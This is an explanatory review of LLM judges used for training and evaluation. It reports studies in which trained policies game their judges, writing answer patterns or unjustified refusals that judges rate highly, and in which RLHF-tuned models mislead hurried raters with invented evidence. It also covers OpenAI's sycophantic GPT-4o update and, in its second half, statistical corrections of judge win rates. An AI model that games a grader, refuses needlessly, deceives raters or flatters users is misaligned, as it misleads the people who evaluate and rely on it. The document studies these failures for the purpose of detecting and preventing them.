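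The judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimisation, and two judges with almost identical agreement led to opposite results. One reason is that the test examples came from models that had not trained against these judges, so they probably included few or none of the responses the policies later learned to write.

For the reasoning judges, testing agreement on the policy's latest responses wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the training judge and the gold judge both gave those responses high grades. The gold judge was itself flawed, so only a comparison with a different standard could have exposed the problem.

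The reasoning judges probably picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Policies trained with judges that had not imitated this reasoning didn't learn to fool the gold judge, which fits this explanation. But imitation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too. In one example from the second Llama policy, GPT-4.1 treated requirements that the response had introduced as if the user had asked for them. Every LLM judge has to read the response it is grading, so other judges may make the same mistake.

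The experiment doesn't show how common this weakness is among judges. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and a judge from another developer might have rejected the responses. The policies trained from Qwen models also did worse on Arena-Hard-V2 than the Llama policy. The study included no human ratings, but a person who asked for an essay and got an unjustified refusal would need little expertise to see that the response was bad.

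### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

A judge may have many faults that a policy never finds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which fault a policy would exploit first. Their policy solved mathematics problems, and an LLM judge compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 known answer patterns that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept as correct.

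For each pattern they measured how often the starting policy writes it and how often the judge wrongly accepts it, called the false-positive rate. Multiplying these gives the pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect to earn in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate.

Each step had 256 responses. If the policy writes a pattern in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. If the policy writes another pattern in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that pattern is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. The method therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern before the second, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge each time it appears.

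Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. The researchers then did ten further runs, recording their predictions before training. Six of these used pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns would be exploited first, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in three.

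A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and had higher accuracy (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original judge in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, and few honest attempts at a hard problem earn any reward. A wrongly accepted answer therefore earns a reward further above the group average, and it pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem.

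These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps. It hardly ever wrote the patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. In the main runs, these examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Exposure predicted only which pattern the policy exploited first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

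The audit is also limited to patterns that somebody has already listed. The strategy in Liu and colleagues' experiment took hundreds of steps to emerge, and nobody could have measured its false-positive rate without knowing what it was. Reading samples from the starting policy might not have revealed it either. If it occurred once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 4,000, the size Lyu and colleagues used to measure how often patterns occur, would have had only a 4% chance of containing it.

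### People with too little time

People can also approve responses for the wrong reasons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned models on two tasks and had people check answers from before and after the tuning. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

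The researchers knew which answers were right because several people had worked out the answers to the reading questions without a time limit, and each program had to pass an average of 34 tests. The table shows the change in the share of all answers that raters approved, and how often they approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
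|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so a developer who relied on these raters would have reported an improvement that hadn't happened. The tuned model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after tuning, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

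In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training setup cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

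They repeated the training with the Arena reward model, full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no over-optimisation. But they also saw none when they cut the passages as before and kept the newer model and prompt, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result.

In that last run, the policy again saw only the start of each passage, the reward model saw none of it, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

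In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that such cuts are common in practice. They add that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either. That fairly describes some human evaluation, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions. The study is good evidence that a model tuned on a poorly informed reward can mislead hurried raters, though ordinary tuning probably misleads them less than the study suggests.

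### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

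Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and none of the evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

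The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also uses such clicks, among other measures, in its user trials. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their clicks will become more agreeable and then do well in a trial that counts the same kind of click.

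OpenAI gives no figures and calls its diagnosis an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed. But the case shows that a model can do well in tests and please users while having a fault serious enough for its developer to withdraw it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

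### Separate judges and changing judges

The simplest precaution is to use one judge for training and another for evaluation. This worked with the non-reasoning judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because the gold judge gave low grades to responses that the training judge had graded highly. It failed when both judges had the same weakness.

A separate evaluation judge should therefore come from a different developer and should not have helped produce the training judge's data. Judges can differ greatly in which patterns they accept. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, while another accepted one pattern on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the others.

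The developer also has to avoid using the evaluation judge to pick the best of many training runs. If each of 20 runs has an independent 5% chance of producing a policy that fools the judge, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The developer will then pick such a policy if fooling the judge earns a higher score than an honest answer can.

Rotating several judges during training makes it harder to exploit a fault that only one of them has. For example, if a pattern appears in 4% of responses, one of four judges might accept it 80% of the time while the others never do. With 256 responses per step, that judge alone would accept an average of 8.2 responses with the pattern per step, but rotating all four judges would lower the average to 2.0. If all four judges accepted a second, equally common pattern 40% of the time, the average would be 4.1 with or without rotation. Rotation would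 therefore protect against the first pattern but leave the second as the most likely to take hold.

Li and colleagues tested a reward that changes during training. Every five steps, a model examined recent responses and their scores and proposed changes to the grading criteria or to how the scores were combined. The system tested each proposal on those responses and adopted it only if it corrected the problem without spoiling other scores. On writing and role-play, this method reduced reward hacking and gave better final results than the alternatives under all three evaluation judges. But the same Qwen model applied the criteria throughout, and LLMs also did the final evaluation, so a fault they all shared could have gone undetected.

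Blocking faults one at a time may not help much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, but the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

### More reasoning and longer audits

More reasoning improved the judges' agreement with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per grade. Their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. The gold judge also gave higher grades to policies trained with the longer-reasoning judges. But the highest grades in this experiment went to policies that deceived the gold judge, so the higher grades aren't evidence that more reasoning makes a judge harder to fool.

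Audits by people with enough time have better support, though nobody in these studies tested them directly. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by reading responses, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed something its other tests had missed. Wen and colleagues used answers from people without a time limit as their standard of correctness, but they didn't vary the time raters had, so their study doesn't show how much a longer limit would help. Giving different groups 3, 30 and 180 minutes to check the same wrong answers would measure this.

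A small audit can catch a fault that has become common in a policy's responses. If 5% of responses have the fault and the auditors always recognise it, checking 100 random responses has a 99% chance of catching it. If 1% have it, the chance is 63%. At the earlier expert price of $47.25 for 15 minutes' work, checking 100 responses would cost about $4,700, or about $19,000 if each took an hour.

Finding a faulty response is easier than recognising what is wrong with it. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled like anyone else. Auditors therefore need the source documents, a way to test code and the freedom to report a suspected problem before they can measure it. They should also read some of the judge's highest-scored responses, because training favours responses that the judge overrates.

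## How can a few human labels correct a judge?

An evaluator who can't afford thousands of human labels can use a few hundred to measure the error in an LLM judge's win rate, then subtract it. This method works for any judge, but it saves less human work than one might expect given how cheap the judge's verdicts are.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. To use it for a win rate, count a verdict as 1 if the new policy wins and 0 if it loses. The evaluator draws comparisons at random, lets the judge decide all of them, and has people decide a random n of them as well. If N comparisons have only a machine verdict, then

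corrected win rate = average judge verdict on the N + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the n.

Suppose the judge gives the new policy a win rate of 62% on 10,000 comparisons. On 500 others that people also label, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 56%. The judge's win rate is 5 points too high on those 500, so we subtract 5 points from 62% to get a corrected win rate of 57%.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Both samples come from the same pool, so the judge's expected average is the same in each. The estimate adds one of the judge's averages and subtracts the other, so they cancel in expectation and leave the expected human average. For example, a judge that always picked the new policy would give it 100% in both samples. The correction would then be −44 points and the estimate 56%, the same as using the 500 human labels alone.

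The evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge errs, but the method treats human verdicts as the truth. If hurried annotators prefer confident wrong answers, the corrected win rate will favor models that give them. The evaluator also has to finalize the judge before using the labels to correct it. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the 500 labels, the judge's error will be smaller on those 500 than on the other 10,000. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers the case where the same labels have to train the predictor and correct it. Its method trains the predictor on part of the labels, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this with a different part held out each time.

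The variance of the corrected win rate is

Var(judge verdict) / N + Var(human verdict − judge verdict) / n.

If the judge and the annotators agree on 80% of comparisons, the standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. The 95% intervals are 57% ± 4.0 points for the corrected rate and 56% ± 4.4 points for the human labels alone. The uncorrected rate's interval, 62% ± 1.0 points, is much narrower but excludes 57%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same problem in real applications, from protein structure to deforestation, where intervals that treated predictions as measurements missed the true value every time.

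### What the machine verdicts are worth

People alone would need about 590 labels to reach a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 10,000 machine verdicts are worth only about 90 human ones. The correction gives the judge full weight although it disagrees with people a fifth of the time. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions the original method can do worse than the human labels alone, and it adjusts the weight to the quality of the predictions. With a weight λ, the estimate becomes

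human average on the n + λ × (judge average on the N − judge average on the n).

The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example, the best λ is 0.57, which gives an estimate of 56.6% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The judge's verdicts improve the precision about as much as 250 more human labels would.

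The table repeats the calculation for other agreement rates, with the other figures unchanged.

| Agreement rate | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, tuned weight | Human labels that the 10,000 verdicts replace, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 250 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 770 |

If the judge agrees with annotators less than about 76% of the time, an evaluator would do better to ignore it than to give it full weight. The agreement rate in the last row may be impossible to reach on many tasks, because annotators' disagreements with each other limit how often any judge can agree with them.

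At the earlier crowd price of $4.65 per label, 250 labels cost about $1,160. The machine verdicts cost about $50 to $450, depending on the length of the judge's reasoning, so the saving is modest. With experts at $47.25 per label, the same verdicts would save about $11,800 in labeling costs.

### The factor-of-two limit

More machine verdicts would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make human labels go further than by a factor of

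1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts on the policy being evaluated. The proof assumes two possible verdicts and a uniformly random choice of what people label. In the example ρ is 0.59 and the factor is 1.54. Even ten million machine verdicts would therefore be worth no more than about 270 human labels. The 4,900 comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of 52% would fall to about 3,200.

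Their main theorem is that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model it judges, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge marks 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. In the best case, it catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are 100 right answers that it marks as wrong. Only half of the 200 answers it marks as wrong are actually wrong, and the factor is 1.8. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and marks 50 right ones as wrong, the share is still half, but the factor drops to 1.25. A judge that marked every answer as right would also be correct 900 times, but it would add no information. Stronger models fail less often, and a judge that makes more mistakes than the model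 can't reliably identify those failures.

This theorem does not apply to the win-rate example because the judge's agreement rate of 80% is higher than the policy's win rate of 57%. It would apply if the policy won 85% of the time, as a much-improved policy might against an old opponent.

In tests on MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of mid-2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it always stayed below two, though it came close for some models. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier applications of such corrections rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

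The limit doesn't hold where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Splitting the test by subject could also help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, but when Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only 6 of 57 MMLU subjects. The theorem also applies to people, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can't replace many expert labels either.

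Evaluators still need human labels even when the judge's agreement rate is high. A judge with an 80% agreement rate can be biased by up to 20 points in either direction, and the bias can differ between models. Dorner and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, such a judge ranks two models reliably only if their true scores differ by more than 40 points.

### Why a correction expires

Human labels would be much more useful if one batch could correct the judge for every later version of the policy. The 5-point correction can't do this, even if the judge's behavior stays the same.

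In the example, the judge agrees with 87% of people's verdicts for the new policy (its sensitivity) and 72% of those against it (its specificity). With these rates, it overstates any true win rate below 68% and understates any above that. Suppose more tuning raises the true win rate to 70%. The judge would report 69%, and subtracting the old 5 points would lower that to 64%, even though it was already too low.

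Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the two rates directly:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula, which dates from 1978, recovers the 70%. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates, and they show that the estimate stays unbiased when the new responses differ in certain ways from the labelled ones. For the original policy, with its 500 labels, however, the standard error would be 3.1 points, larger than with the human labels alone. The formula is still attractive because it might let an evaluator reuse old labels.

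Correcting with old labels requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and training against a judge tends to change them. Suppose that tuning raises the policy's scores from the judge, but people still prefer the policy 56% of the time. When people prefer the other response, the judge now agrees with them only 55% of the time, and the policy's win rate under the judge is 68%. Subtracting 5 points gives 63%, and the formula with the old rates gives 69%. Either result would look like a large improvement over 56%. Fresh human labels would give a correction of −12 points and bring the estimate back to 56%.

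Reweighting the old labels is another option. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the correction also works for a new population if the evaluator knows how much more or less common each case has become, and if people would still judge each case the same way. For a tuned policy, the weight is the density ratio from the discussion of distribution shift, and most old labels then contribute almost nothing. By the usual rule, n weighted labels are about as informative as n / (1 + χ²) fresh ones. For best-of-16, 500 old labels would be equivalent to about 60 fresh ones, and for best-of-1,000 to only one. Reweighting also can't supply labels for responses the old policy never wrote.

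*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may fit one model better than the other. The evaluator therefore needs fresh human labels for each model. Checking first whether the old correction still holds is a poor way to save labels, because even with 200 fresh labels, a standard test would detect the change from −5 to −12 points less than half the time.

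### Which comparisons to send to people

Human labels are most informative where the judge is often wrong. Suppose the judge is confident on 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons, where it agrees with people 92% of the time, and unsure on the other 4,000, where it agrees 62% of the time. Its overall agreement rate is again 80%. The variance is lowest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the judge's error in that group. With 500 human labels, about 296 would go to the unsure group and 204 to the confident one. This lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to about 1.9, the same reduction that 75 more labels would give.

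The evaluator then has to undo the uneven sampling by weighting each labelled difference between human and judge by the inverse of its chance of selection. A comparison the judge was unsure about had a 7.4% chance and stands for about 13.5 comparisons, while one it was confident about had a 3.4% chance and stands for about 29. If the judge is 2 points too generous when confident and 9.5 when unsure, the weighted average gives the right correction, −5 points. A plain average over the 500 labels would give −6.4.

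Every comparison must have some chance of being labelled by a person, because weights can't make up for cases that people never see. Procedures that ask people only about doubtful cases don't meet this requirement. In the debate method that Ban and colleagues tested, people settled the 3.5% of cases on which the two copies of the model still disagreed. This improves individual labels efficiently, but if 5% of the remaining verdicts were wrong, all in favour of the same policy, the win rate would be off by almost 5 points and the human labels would not show the error. Having people also label a random sample of the agreed cases would fix this. Annotators in that study also saw the models' arguments, which may help them find evidence but could sway them. When the labels are used to correct a judge, hiding its verdict and reasoning from annotators is safer.

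Choosing examples more cleverly often helps little. Hakimi and colleagues tried four methods of picking the most informative comments to label, and none was reliably better than random sampling. However, they were choosing examples to train a classifier, not to estimate a rate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied which pairs to show a judge in order to find the top items in a ranking. With 120 queries, careful selection alone raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51, while modelling the judge's bias alone raised it to 0.61 and doing both raised it to 0.82.

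The right allocation depends on the judge's error rates, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. For their formula, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect labelled responses before dividing the rest of the budget. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of response.

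### A test for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to replace further human labelling. The rule needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled.

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, count how many of the others agree with that annotator and how many agree with the judge.
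2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

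Suppose we compare the judge with one annotator on 100 items. The judge matches the other annotators better on 12 items, the annotator matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. The judge therefore does at least as well as the annotator on 82% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With ε = 0.2, the judge wins against this annotator (p = 0.006), but with ε = 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.23). Because a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, the evaluator should choose ε before seeing the results.

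Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4 had agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. None of the six models beat any of the three expert annotators on MT-Bench when given the full data and a plain prompt. The experts agreed with each other on only 66% of comparisons, and the test is hard to pass when annotators disagree, so this result doesn't prove that the models were worse judges than people.

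The test also needs enough labels from each annotator. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied it to 288 annotators who had rated only ten pairs each, far too few to test the judge against any one of them. The paper instead reported the average share of cases in which the judge did at least as well as the annotator left out.

A judge that passes the test can stand in for one more annotator, but its win rate may still be biased. Different annotators' biases partly cancel out, whereas a single judge has the same bias in all 10,000 comparisons. It could overstate the new policy's win rate by 5 points, and an evaluator who stopped collecting human labels couldn't detect the error.
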